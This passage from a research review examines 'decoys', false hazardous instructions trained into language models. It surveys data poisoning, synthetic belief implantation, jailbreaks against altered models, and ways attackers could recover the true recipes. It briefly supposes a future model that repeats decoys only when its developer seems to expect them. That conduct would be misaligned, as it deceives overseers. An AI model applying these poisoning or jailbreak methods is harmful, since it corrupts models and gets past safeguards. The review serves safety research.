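These results are alarming for medicine, where even a few wrong answers can hurt patients, so an attacker can succeed by making a model slightly less reliable. Decoys need a much higher error rate because they have to make correct instructions rare. If each setting of the cake recipe had a 7% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the whole recipe would still be right about 70% of the time.

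The 0.001% figure can also mislead because it is a share of the whole corpus. If the corpus contained, for illustration, 10 million tokens of true text about vaccines, one million false tokens would make up about 9% of the text on the subject. The share of text on the same subject is probably more useful for judging whether false text will outweigh an established fact.

The two poisoning studies used similar amounts of false text. Souly and colleagues used 420,000 tokens and reliably taught models a new response to a trigger, while Alber and colleagues used one million and made a small fraction of answers about a familiar subject wrong. The studies used different models and measured different things, so this is not a controlled comparison. But the results are what one would expect if adding a new association is easier than replacing an established one.

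The studies also suggest different cost estimates for larger models. TechSpot quotes the medical researchers' estimate that a similar attack on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. This is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much data, which assumes that their share of the data has to stay constant. If the number needed stayed constant instead, as it did for triggers, 2,000 would be enough. Either amount would be cheap to generate. Coordinated decoys that are realistic and reliably fail would cost more, because an expert would have to check them.

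### Junk data and false facts that last

False text might also work by taking up room in a model, leaving less for true knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on data that was one-eighth useful facts and seven-eighths junk. Each useful fact appeared 100 times. When the junk resembled random knowledge, the models stored much less of the useful information unless training went on for much longer. In one version, models shown each useful fact 300 times stored about as much as models shown each fact 100 times without junk.

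Decoys are unlikely to suppress dangerous knowledge in this way. They would normally make up a tiny fraction of the pretraining text, far less than the seven-eighths that was junk in the experiment. The junk also took up storage without contradicting the useful facts, whereas a decoy contradicts the real recipe. Adding enough text to crowd out a weapons recipe would probably crowd out much harmless knowledge too.

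Allen-Zhu and Li also report that models can detect which web domains are rich in knowledge and learn more from them. Decoys posted on obscure websites might therefore affect a model less than the same number posted on knowledge-rich domains.

Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, tested how long false facts last by inserting made-up paragraphs while fine-tuning a model of 8 billion parameters. Some paragraphs contradicted common knowledge, some used the same keywords in ordinary statements, and others contained the same words in random order. The model still remembered a contradictory paragraph 10,000 training steps after the last of 200 differently worded versions. With only 10 presentations, it still remembered some of the keywords for that long. It forgot the ordinary and jumbled paragraphs much sooner.

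This supports the idea that false text can persist, but the conditions made persistence easy. The later training was on general instructions and did not teach the true version of each fact. The main test was whether the model could predict the keywords when given the surrounding text of the false paragraph. A model could pass that test and still give the true answer to a plain question.

The paragraphs were also deliberately outlandish, whereas a decoy has to look plausible. If a model responds to a decoy as it does to the ordinary paragraphs, it may forget the decoy faster. But unlike the ordinary paragraphs, a decoy contradicts the true recipe, so the results for those paragraphs may not apply to decoys.

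Sun and colleagues were also able to erase the false facts. When they kept only the largest 15% or so of the parameter changes made during training, the model lost almost all trace of the contradictory paragraphs but retained what it had learned from the main task. This method works on the changes made while the false facts were being added, so an outsider would probably need a copy of the model from before the decoys were added, and could simply use that copy instead.

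Training a model on surprising text can also affect its answers to other questions. In a follow-up paper, *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) taught a model that people associate joy with the colour vermilion. The model then sometimes gave vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water or human skin. Across 1,320 texts, this spillover was much stronger when the model had given the text's keyword (here, "vermilion") a probability below about one in a thousand before training.

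Two methods reduced the effect by 50–95%: rewriting the text so that the surprising word came less abruptly, and discarding the largest parameter changes. This suggests that decoys should use false values to which the model already assigns some probability. A slightly wrong oven temperature should spread less to other recipes than an absurd one, though nobody appears to have tested this on procedures.

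A model may not reliably learn a false answer even when it doesn't already know the true one. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on altered facts, such as Paris being the capital of Germany. For facts it had not known beforehand, the trained model gave the false answer in 55.6% of cases, the true answer in 7.1%, and neither in 37.2%. The altered data had not contained the true answers.

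## What happened when models were trained on false hazardous text

In 2025, two research teams published direct tests of training models on false text about dangerous subjects, and their results were nearly opposite. Wang and colleagues trained a finished chatbot on false instructions, and after a jailbreak it almost always gave the false version. O'Brien and colleagues mixed false biology papers into the annealing stage of training, and their models often scored higher afterwards on a test of real biology knowledge.

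### Writing a false world

Wang and colleagues used SDF and based every document on one detailed description of the false world, called a universe context. For the cake recipe, this might describe a world where bakers heat their ovens to 450°F and cookery teachers explain why. The researcher lists key facts from the description, such as the oven temperature and the frozen butter. For each fact, a language model lists kinds of document that might mention it, such as cookbooks and oven reviews. It turns each kind into specific ideas, such as a review of a particular oven, then writes and revises several documents for each idea.

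The target model therefore learns the claim from text that resembles web pages, and later repeats it in conversation.

Training used 10,000 to 80,000 documents, usually once each. Using more documents implanted the claims more firmly in every model tested. With Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, repeating the documents and adjusting all the parameters instead of training a small added set also helped.

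The format of the training documents affected how much general ability the models lost. OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted only chat exchanges, so the researchers presented each document as the chatbot's reply to a fixed message. This implanted the claims more firmly, but GPT-4o-mini lost a lot of ability, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 lost very little.

At first, revising the documents seemed to make a dramatic difference. In June 2025 the team found that this was partly due to a bug: the language model that wrote the drafts had never received the universe context. Some drafts therefore contradicted it, and revision had been correcting those contradictions. Once the team fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly.

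The bug suggests that contradictions between documents weaken the effect. The researchers also trained one model on a million tokens of finished documents and another on a million tokens of paraphrases of the universe context. The two did about equally well on the team's strictest test, in which a model sees both versions of a claim and has to choose the true one. Variety in the kinds of document may therefore matter less than agreement about the facts.

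A developer can also supply the false account without training the model, by putting it in the system prompt, the instructions placed before every conversation. This worked at least as well as SDF for plausible claims, but much worse for implausible ones. A good decoy is plausible, so a developer who runs a model on its own servers might not need to train it on decoys. A system prompt would not help with an open-weight model, because anyone running the model can delete the prompt.

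### Four dangerous topics

The Anthropic experiment on dangerous knowledge used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on false accounts of how to make ricin, methamphetamine and a Molotov cocktail, and how to break into a laboratory of the highest biosafety level.

The altered models refused direct requests for help with these topics. The researchers then used a jailbreak that fills a very long prompt with examples of the behaviour the attacker wants, and included 400 examples. The models then complied, but almost always gave the false information.

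Here the false version prevailed although the model had presumably learned the true one in pretraining.

The researchers also tried an automated attack, in which a program searches for a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply. After 250 rounds, the attack had failed against the original Claude 3.5 Haiku but succeeded against the altered models, which gave the false version every time.

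The decoys also worked under this attack for the four topics they covered. But the altered models were easier to break than the original. If that weakness extends to other requests, an attacker could get true answers on every dangerous subject the decoys did not cover.

Training on false hazardous text may have made the models slightly more harmful. Their score on HarmBench, which tests how models respond to a wide range of harmful requests, fell from 0.96 to 0.90. If 1 is a perfect score, the shortfall more than doubled, from 0.04 to 0.10. In their appendix, Wang and colleagues describe the altered models as slightly more harmful, but their introduction describes the models' safety as otherwise unaffected.

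The cause is uncertain. Fine-tuning of almost any kind can weaken refusals, but when the team used SDF to implant harmless false claims, such as the cake-baking tips, in the same model, they found little effect on safety tests. Perhaps documents full of dangerous instructions, even false ones, make a model more willing to write such instructions. To test this, researchers could train another copy on the same number of harmless documents and attack it in the same way. Developers might be able to prevent the problem by training the model to keep its refusals while it learns the decoys, as Russinovich did.

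The models' general ability hardly changed. Because two of the topics involve chemistry, the researchers checked the models' scores on college chemistry questions and found no drop. This is limited reassurance, since a broad chemistry exam may contain few questions close to either topic. Wang and colleagues list the effect on related harmless subjects as an open question.

The experiment also does not show whether the false answers would fool anyone. The sample answer the team printed, about the Molotov cocktail, is so far from anything workable that many people without expertise would probably notice, which makes it too obvious to count as a decoy. It may be harder to make a model prefer a false version that differs from the true one in a single detail, or it may be easier because the change is less surprising, and the four topics tested do not show which.

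Wang and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say that several ways around the decoys need more study. An attacker might compare many answers, give the model tools to look up the facts, or train it further. The researchers took models implanted with harmless false claims and fine-tuned them on unrelated maths problems, and the claims did not weaken. Training on the true version of a claim would be a much harder test.

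Other researchers have since taken up the method. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* replicated some of the Anthropic results but identified measurement as the core problem, because models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that are easy to check. *Believe It or Not* found in October 2025 that SDF often, but not always, implants claims deeply. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, uses SDF frequently, according to its *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*. This work makes it more likely that the basic method is sound, but it is weaker evidence about decoys, which have to replace enough of a procedure to make it fail.

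### Thousands of false biology papers

To see whether false biology would add to the protection from filtering, O'Brien and colleagues started from a collection of 24,453 documents that other researchers had assembled for experiments on removing biology knowledge from models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote each passage separately, in two ways:

- For the "weakly" corrupted version, it had to leave common knowledge alone and change only material at college level or above. It replaced numbers, technical terms and names with plausible but wrong ones, and occasionally invented a word.
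- In the "strongly" corrupted version, it kept the main subject of each paragraph but replaced the information about it with school-level material on the parts of a cell.

In a sponge cake recipe, for example, a weakly corrupted page might keep the advice to grease the tin but change the oven temperature. A strongly corrupted page would still be nominally about sponge cake but would discuss the parts of a bicycle.

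The researchers mixed these papers into the annealing data for their 6.9-billion-parameter models. If the rewritten papers were about as long as the originals, one copy of the full set would be roughly 150 million tokens, or 0.3% of the annealing text. The papers were still probably a large share of the models' training text on these subjects, because the filter had removed most of the true text.

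O'Brien and colleagues tested biology knowledge with two versions of WMDP-Bio. One was multiple choice and left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other was a completion test that presented the model with one answer at a time. The researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer and counted the most probable one as its choice.

Their study attacks models in four main ways:

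- **Example questions.** The attacker puts 16 answered questions in the prompt before the real one.
- **Automated prompts.** A program searches for text that makes correct answers more likely.
- **Changes to activations.** The attacker alters the numbers that the model computes internally while reading a prompt.
- **Fine-tuning.** The attacker trains the model on the biology collection for up to 10,000 steps.

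The false papers helped in only one case. Under fine-tuning attacks, models trained on them improved slightly more slowly on the multiple-choice test than models trained on filtered data alone. On the completion test, and under the other attacks, the false papers did not help and sometimes made the models less resistant. The models' scores rose in many cases.

The fine-tuning attack was a severe test of the decoys because it used the same collection of papers that Claude had rewritten, so the model was in effect given the correct version of every false paper it had read. A real attacker might have much less true text. O'Brien and colleagues note that the collection and the related tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and suggest that obtaining good data could be a serious obstacle for attackers.

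### Why false papers might raise a test score

The rise in scores is surprising, since false biology should not teach a model true biology. O'Brien and colleagues offer two explanations, both as speculation.

One possible explanation is that the papers made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them exploit patterns in the test without knowing the answers. Such patterns are common in WMDP-Bio. Three language models that saw only the answer options all picked the right one for 405 of its 1,273 questions. The team's unfiltered model scored 73% on those questions and 43% on the rest. Even the most strictly filtered model scored 49% on them, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

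However, the multiple-choice test used in the main experiments left out these 405 questions, and the completion test does not let a model compare options directly. Some clues probably remain. For example, a model trained on thousands of pages of biology, true or false, may assign higher probability to technical answers than to vague ones.

Familiarity with the multiple-choice format alone cannot explain much. In a separate check, the researchers fine-tuned a filtered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents with dangerous biology removed, and its score on the harder questions rose by only about two percentage points. If the false papers did help the models to guess, they probably did so through their vocabulary and subject matter.

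Claude rewrote each paper in isolation, so the collection never described a consistent false biology. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that the papers therefore failed to implant coherent false beliefs. That would explain the lack of protection, but not the higher scores.

Another possibility, inferred from the rewriting instructions, is that the papers still contained useful, accurate information. In the weakly corrupted version, Claude was supposed to leave everything below college level unchanged, and it may also have failed to alter some of the advanced material. The filtered models had read little about these subjects, so correct background could have helped them even alongside false details.

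This explanation fits the strongly corrupted version less well, because Claude was told to replace nearly everything for it. Experts could check the explanation by counting how many test answers survive in the rewritten papers.

The invented words may also have been ineffective. If a false paper replaces a real term with a made-up one, the model learns an answer that never appears among the four options, so there is no particular reason for it to reject the correct one.

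### Wrong answers from small models

O'Brien and colleagues ran a separate test of incompetent compliance on two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models built by other researchers. One was trained on ordinary data, and the other on data without toxic and harmful text.

The team fine-tuned these models on incompetent answers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had produced from a dataset of harmful requests and answers. They then attacked the models and gave them 250 harmful requests from a separate part of the dataset. GPT-4o graded the responses for willingness to comply, correctness and detail. A willing answer that was sure to fail should have scored low on correctness.

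Training on false hazardous text largely failed to protect the models against attacks, which included further fine-tuning on up to 3,900 harmful requests and answers for about 1,200 steps. In the same experiment, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful requests, did protect the models, so the test could detect a protection that worked.

GPT-4o may have been better at detecting some protections than others, because a scrambled answer is easier to recognise as useless than a good decoy, which looks correct. If GPT-4o missed some of the errors, it would have graded successful decoys as harmful answers. This is a realistic concern because the human expert in Russinovich's later study found many fatal flaws that a language-model judge had missed.

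The small models also had to generalise, because the researchers trained them on wrong answers to some requests and tested them on others. A model could generalise by developing a broad tendency to give bad instructions, or by learning enough about the subject to produce plausible errors. Both may be difficult for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that the result applies to large models.

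Russinovich's decoys did carry over to unseen requests in most of his models. But his training method was also very different, so model size is only one possible reason why the results differ.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single comparison between them isolates a cause.

| | Wang and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues, biology papers | O'Brien and colleagues, wrong answers |
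|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.9 billion parameters, no chat training | 1.7 billion parameters, chat models |
| True knowledge beforehand | Probably present | Mostly filtered out | Not measured separately |
| False text | New documents based on one account per topic | Existing papers, rewritten separately | Existing answers, rewritten separately |
| Training stage | Fine-tuning | Annealing | Fine-tuning |
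| Test | Written answers on the same topics | Choice among fixed answers | Written answers to new requests |
| Attacks | Prompts | Prompts, altered activations, fine-tuning | Prompts, altered activations, fine-tuning |
| Result | Almost always false | Little or no benefit; scores often rose | Largely ineffective |

The two studies' baseline models differed in how much they already knew. Wang and colleagues compared a model with decoys to the same model without them, which left the decoys plenty of room to help. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering plus decoys to filtering alone. They report that filtered models already did no better than chance on the completion test, in the version of their study published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. False papers could therefore raise that score but hardly lower it.

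This explanation is an inference, and it accounts for only part of the result. Fine-tuning attacks can raise a filtered model's score, which gives decoys something to prevent, yet the false papers helped only slightly. But the explanation means the biology experiment provides little evidence about how well decoys work in a model trained on unfiltered data.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that coherence could explain why they failed where the Anthropic team had succeeded. Anthropic's comparisons between sets of documents support this explanation, as do Krestnikov's results on maths, in which consistent errors competed with the truth much better than random ones. Neither O'Brien's team nor Anthropic's appears to have compared coherent and scattered versions of the same dangerous claims. The incompetent answers had a similar weakness, since Claude rewrote each one without a shared account of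 what was false.

False text is also harder to keep consistent across a whole field than across four topics. A researcher can write a consistent false account of one cake, but to falsify thousands of papers about baking, someone would have to choose a false value for every important fact and use it in every paper. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that work at this scale may need carefully designed datasets.

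The difference between fine-tuning and annealing could matter too, although this is also an inference. In the Anthropic experiment, the model's last training consisted entirely of false documents. In annealing, the false papers were scattered through 50 billion tokens of other text.

However, synthetic documents can have strong effects even when models are trained on them before fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended behaviour, between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning. Two models that then received identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on what the documents described. These documents did not have to displace established scientific facts, so the result shows only that training at an earlier stage does not by itself prevent synthetic documents from working.

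A model can do badly on one kind of test and well on another with the same knowledge. Suppose a model has learned both the correct temperature for a cake, 350°F, and a false one, 450°F, and usually writes 450°F when someone asks for the recipe. If a multiple-choice question offers only 250°F, 300°F, 350°F and 400°F, the model may well pick 350°F because the false value is missing. It would then appear to know the correct temperature, even though someone who followed its recipe would usually ruin the cake.

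Written answers are closer to what a real user would see, which favours the Anthropic test. But they show only which version the model gives, and the true version may still be stored. Multiple-choice questions can detect it, although a model can also score well on them by good guessing. Both results could therefore be correct, because decoys may change the answer a model usually gives without removing the true version.

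If the true version remains in the model, fine-tuning is the attack most likely to bring it back. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes tests in which researchers took models that had supposedly lost certain facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and measured their accuracy on the rest. No unlearning technique came close to halving that accuracy. The article describes teaching false facts as a promising way to do better. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose fine-tuning as a stricter test, but their jailbreaks did not change the model's parameters.

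Researchers could test some of these explanations without another large pretraining run. O'Brien and colleagues, who paid for their pretraining runs under a $476,000 computing contract, have released both filtered and unfiltered models. Other researchers could fine-tune one copy of each model on a coherent set of false documents and another on the same number of papers with scattered errors. They could then test every copy with written and multiple-choice questions, before and after retraining it on part of the true material. This would separate the effects of coherence, prior knowledge and test format. To find out whether the training stage matters, they would also have to repeat the annealing.

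## Whether a capable model can tell the true version from the decoy

Whether decoys keep working as models improve depends on three separate things: whether a model repeats the decoy when asked for the recipe, whether it still holds the true recipe in its parameters, and whether it can work out which of the two is true.

A decoy gives full protection only if the model has learned the false version and not the true one. A model that says cakes bake at 450°F may have learned only that figure, but it may also have learned 350°F and default to the wrong answer. It may even have learned enough about how heat affects sugar to identify the error when asked. If the model still stores 350°F, further training may bring it back. If it can also tell which temperature is right, an attacker may only need to ask it to check.

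The experiments on false hazardous text mostly measured whether models repeat it. Evidence on the other two points comes largely from harmless false claims.

### Using a claim and doubting it

Wang and colleagues counted a model as believing a claim if it consistently behaved as though the claim were true. By that standard, synthetic document finetuning (SDF) implanted all but the most implausible claims, and the level of belief was roughly the same across three Claude models from 2024. The cake-baking tips were among the most implausible claims, so a subtler decoy might be easier to implant.

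*Believe It or Not*, by an overlapping team, looked more closely at belief depth. The researchers implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. They examined how the model represented the claims internally, but most of their tests concerned its behaviour:

- **Use in related tasks.** They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe heat safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Each answer should change if cakes bake at 450°F.
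- **Persistence under challenge.** They told the model that it had recently been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that stated the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns.

One study compared synthetic document finetuning (SDF) with two methods that need less computation. One states the claim in a persuasive system prompt, and the other, mechanistic editing, changes the particular parameters that seem to store a fact. Mechanistic editing did badly throughout. The system prompt and SDF both led the model to use false claims in related tasks, but only models trained with SDF kept to those claims when challenged. They often argued back against Claude, citing supporting details from the false world.

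This contrast shows why a model's repeating a claim is weak evidence that it believes the claim. In another check, the researchers told an unaltered model to pretend a claim was true. It did well on ordinary questions, but much worse when also told to scrutinise its reasoning.

A model can use a false claim in its reasoning and still identify the claim as false when asked. Researchers implanted a false law of gravity in a model, under which doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the pull between them to an eighth, instead of the quarter given by Newton's law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers showed it a passage stating the law and asked what was wrong, it identified the law as false.

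An attacker could ask for a recipe, then paste it into a new conversation and ask the model to find the mistakes. That would probably work for claims as far-fetched as the gravity law. For most of the other false claims, the models usually failed to find the falsehood.

| Kind of claim | Example | Under challenge | Probe trained on other implanted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually kept | Missed every claim |
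| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually kept | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually kept | Detected |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Fragile | Detected |

A developer may be able to predict which decoys a model will come to believe. Before training, the researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false answer. That probability predicted SDF's success fairly well, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures. Asking the model to rate a claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 worked less well.

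### Looking for belief inside the model

The last column of the table comes from a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether a statement is true. The researchers trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to the implanted claims. Except for the most obvious falsehoods, the probes mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. But claims given only in a system prompt also did well on this test, even though the model abandoned them when challenged, so passing it is weak evidence that a model believes a claim.

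The stricter test in *Believe It or Not* used a smaller model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in it, and also included 20 facts they had not implanted in the test. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 subjects, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each subject. Such a probe can use any signal that separates implanted falsehoods from everything else, as long as it also works on a new subject.

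The model detected most of the false claims, including the subtle technical ones, such as the claim about Roman concrete. This is a bad sign for decoys, which resemble that claim much more than the one about golf.

The researchers caution that a model may believe a claim even if a probe can pick it out. Their synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seemed to respond partly to how normal or hypothetical a statement sounded. Any signal that marks the decoys would still help an attacker, even if it has nothing to do with truth. Developers could try to remove such signals by writing decoys in a duller style.

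Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for signs that a model internally represents a claim as false while stating it as true. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of a model into the words they point towards, and measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "incorrect" appeared. These words appeared clearly when the original 8-billion-parameter model processed a false claim. In models trained on the claim with SDF, they appeared no more strongly than for true facts. The same models still represented other false claims as false.

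This result is compatible with the stricter probe's, because the lens shows whether the model registers an answer as false while giving it, whereas the probe looks for any difference in how the model represents true versions and decoys. The results suggest that a model can give a decoy without any internal sign of doubt and still represent it differently enough for someone with labelled examples to detect.

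SDF may also make a model worse at sorting fact from fiction in general. Sutradhar and Roger gave models a mix of real things, famous fictions such as Hogwarts, and invented names such as the Ondari River, and asked whether each was real. Models trained with ordinary SDF lost some of their ability to tell these apart.

The researchers were mainly testing a different method, in which a developer trains one model on documents about thousands of false claims. Each document begins with a tag that states its claim, and the model learns to treat the tag's contents as its own knowledge. After training on 10,000 claims, the model used a new claim without crediting the prompt in 86% of answers to simple questions, versus 9% for the original model. A company that runs its own model could use this method to change decoys without retraining. But the model abandoned these claims under challenge more often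 than claims implanted with SDF, and some tests may overstate the results for versions of the model also rewarded for not mentioning the tag.

### Roger's stricter test

Fabien Roger, an Anthropic researcher who worked on Wang and colleagues' synthetic document finetuning (SDF) experiments, proposed a harder test in an online discussion of the results. He thought that questioning a weak model gives decent evidence of what it believes, but he was pessimistic about relying on the same questions for a powerful model that understands its situation, since it might know more than it says.

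His test works as follows:

1. Implant 100 false facts in a model.
2. Take 50 of them and train the model to distinguish them from true facts.
3. Test whether it can now distinguish the other 50.

The training encourages the model to use any information that distinguishes the true versions from the implanted ones. If the model still stores the true versions, or if the implanted facts share a recognisable trace, it can learn to rely on that, and the skill should carry over to the remaining facts. Without such information, it should do no better than chance.

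Suppose each of 50 questions shows the true and false versions of a baking fact. A model that guesses will get about 25 right, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so a score of 33 or more would be unlikely to come from guessing. Even a modest score could matter, because a model that picks the true value 70% of the time, independently for each of the cake recipe's five settings, would produce the whole recipe 17% of the time, compared with 3% by guessing.

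An attacker could run a version of this test on a model with decoys. They would need to be able to fine-tune the model and to know the truth about some of its false claims, perhaps by checking them in a library. The training would then help with the claims they could not check.

Roger thought the models in Anthropic's experiments would probably fail, as the models had in his earlier work, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024). The retraining tests on unlearned models described earlier come from that study.

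They defined removal strictly. Let Y be the true answer to a question, θ the model's parameters after it has learned the answer, and U(θ) the parameters after unlearning. The information is gone only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In the cake example, suppose a developer has overwritten the oven temperature with 450°F. The true temperature is gone only if nothing in the parameters would let anyone tell whether the model had originally learned 350°F or, say, 325°F.

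Deeb and Roger estimated how much the model still knew by retraining it on 628 of the facts and testing it on 157 others, since nobody can calculate this directly for a large model. They chose facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, so any improvement on the test had to come from knowledge the model still held.

"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" tested three unlearning methods, including training on incorrect answers. For facts learned in pretraining, retraining after unlearning brought accuracy back to at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, with every method. Training on incorrect answers was also the least effective method at lowering accuracy initially.

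This result is discouraging for decoys, but the experiment did not test them directly. For each question, the researchers trained the model on a separate statement for every wrong option, so no body of documents supported any single error. The frequency arithmetic for the cake recipe suggests that the same error repeated across many documents would compete better with the truth, and it might make the truth harder to recover.

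The results also depended on how the model had learned the facts. When Deeb and Roger first fine-tuned it on the birth years of invented people, and then on incorrect years, its accuracy on the test recovered to less than 35%. A model that had never seen the birth years could reach 31%. Knowledge from fine-tuning may be shallower and easier to overwrite. Weapons knowledge would normally come from pretraining, so the less encouraging result applies unless the developer has filtered out the true text.

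Retraining can recover hidden facts even when a developer trains a model to hide individual details rather than a whole subject. Deeb and Roger trained a model to hide some people's birth years while still giving other people's. Its accuracy on the hidden years fell to 35%, but retraining quickly raised it to 83%. Deeb and Roger note that more natural cases of hidden knowledge might behave differently.

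Nobody appears to have published Roger's exact test on a model trained with decoys. The closest substitute is the stricter probe in *Believe It or Not*, which also learns from labelled claims and is tested on new ones. The probe is a much simpler classifier than a fine-tuned model, so if it can detect subtle technical falsehoods, fine-tuning would probably teach a model to detect them too.

### Will stronger models sort the two versions?

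The argument that decoys will stop working is roughly that stronger models will notice more of the ways a decoy differs from the truth. A decoy must differ in some way that matters, and stronger models know more science, judge sources and style better, and can use tools to check what they have learned. On this argument, decoys will eventually fool only models too weak to help much with making weapons.

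Jan Kulveit made a related argument in his exchange with Sam Marks about SDF. He compared altered models to party members in the Soviet Union, who learned the claims in *Pravda* and repeated them in the right settings without necessarily believing them. He expected that a model reflecting on its synthetic facts would recognize many of them as lies. Marks replied that the training documents looked like web pages and did not teach the chatbot to recite anything, but he agreed that experiments would have to settle the question.

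The evidence so far mostly favours Marks. *Believe It or Not* implanted six false claims in models from several families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models believed the claims at least as firmly as smaller ones. After training on synthetic conversations, the largest model in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family believed them most firmly.

Longer reasoning made little difference either. The team told Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason before answering, to think critically about its knowledge and look for contradictions. It reasoned for up to 1,200 tokens but switched between the false and true versions in no more than about 10% of cases. In one example, it recalled that 350°F is the common advice for cakes but still settled on the decoy, 450°F.

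The researchers also trained some of the models on 40,000 paraphrases of Anthropic's article about SDF before implanting the false claims, but this had no noticeable effect on whether the models believed those claims.

These results may not hold for newer models. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones are now in use. The researchers stopped at 1,200 tokens because Qwen began to repeat itself, but newer models can reason productively for much longer. The researchers also suggest that current training may not teach models to question their own beliefs. Developers might well start teaching this to make models' answers more reliable on every other subject.

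### What could give a decoy away

The false law of gravity is easy for a model to detect because it conflicts with so much else the model knows. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, the planets could not keep stable orbits. A wrong oven temperature has fewer consequences that a model could check. Still, a participant in the discussion of Wang and colleagues' work argued that false documents would also have to reflect indirect effects, such as what bakers would buy if recipes called for frozen butter. Decoys would have to cover more of these effects to fool a model that knows more.

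In Krestnikov's maths experiments, training alone mostly did not make models reject consistent false rules. He expected models to reject complicated rules more strongly, and tested this by making a false rule more complicated, so that a model had to memorise up to 64 numbers to apply it. But in a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solutions received between 51% and 56% of the probability, with no upward trend as the false rule became more complicated. These models are tiny, however, and they were not reasoning about whether the rules made sense.

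Models can learn during training which sources to trust. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a model on statements about who each alias referred to. One random tag marked statements that agreed with the other training data, and another marked statements that contradicted it. They then trained the model on statements about new aliases, some with each tag, without any other data to show which were right. When the model later answered questions about the new aliases, it relied more on statements with the reliable tag.

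The effect was small but clear. It first appeared in models with about 1 billion parameters, grew with model size, and weakened when the tags indicated reliability less consistently. In one test, the model relied even more on statements with a tag it had never seen before, a result that remains unexplained.

If decoys share a recognisable feature, such as a website or a writing style, and other documents keep contradicting them, a large model might learn to discount everything with that feature. A developer could make this less likely by varying the decoys' apparent sources or by removing the true text that contradicts them.

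The names attached to a document seem to matter much less. *Believe It or Not* rewrote its synthetic documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all, and the models' beliefs hardly changed. This is compatible with the experiment on tags, because the models had no record of these institutions being right or wrong about anything else.

Warning a model that a document is false may not stop it from learning the document's claims. The same researchers put a notice at the top of every synthetic document, saying that it had been inserted into the training data to make models believe something false. In another version, they also explained which parts were false. These notices weakened belief in the most obvious falsehoods but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. The model easily recognised the documents as untrustworthy when the researchers asked about them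 directly.

A model that can recognise a decoy can still learn from it. The argument that capable models will see through decoys assumes that they apply their judgement during training, and this is one of its main weaknesses. For the same reason, a recipe marked as fiction could mislead a model more than its label suggests.

One kind of instruction did prevent the model from learning the claim. The researchers trained it on conversations in which a system prompt told it to pretend the claim was true, and it did not believe the claim once they removed the prompt. They suspect the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. A future model that recognised decoys during training might do something similar without being told to. It might repeat the decoys when its developer seemed to expect them and give the correct information otherwise.

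The original Llama model rated many of the synthetic documents as obviously machine-written, yet training on them still changed its answers. The documents' style is more useful to someone questioning the finished model. When asked whether it had any surprising or unconventional beliefs, a trained model often named the implanted claim, probably because the documents so often described it as surprising.

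Models also sometimes named the claim when the researchers told them they had recently been trained on false information. But they named it about as often when told the information was true, which suggests that the subject was unusually prominent in the model, not that the model treated the claim as false. Still, an attacker who identified the implanted claim would know what to check. Mixing the synthetic documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages reduced the problem. Starting each synthetic document with a fixed marker, which the model was not trained to predict, reduced it further.

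A model that can search the web doesn't have to identify the decoy from memory. If the true recipe is public, the model may find it and notice that it conflicts with the decoy. It would then have to decide which version to trust. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting information from invented sources. The models favored information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media, but repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse this preference.

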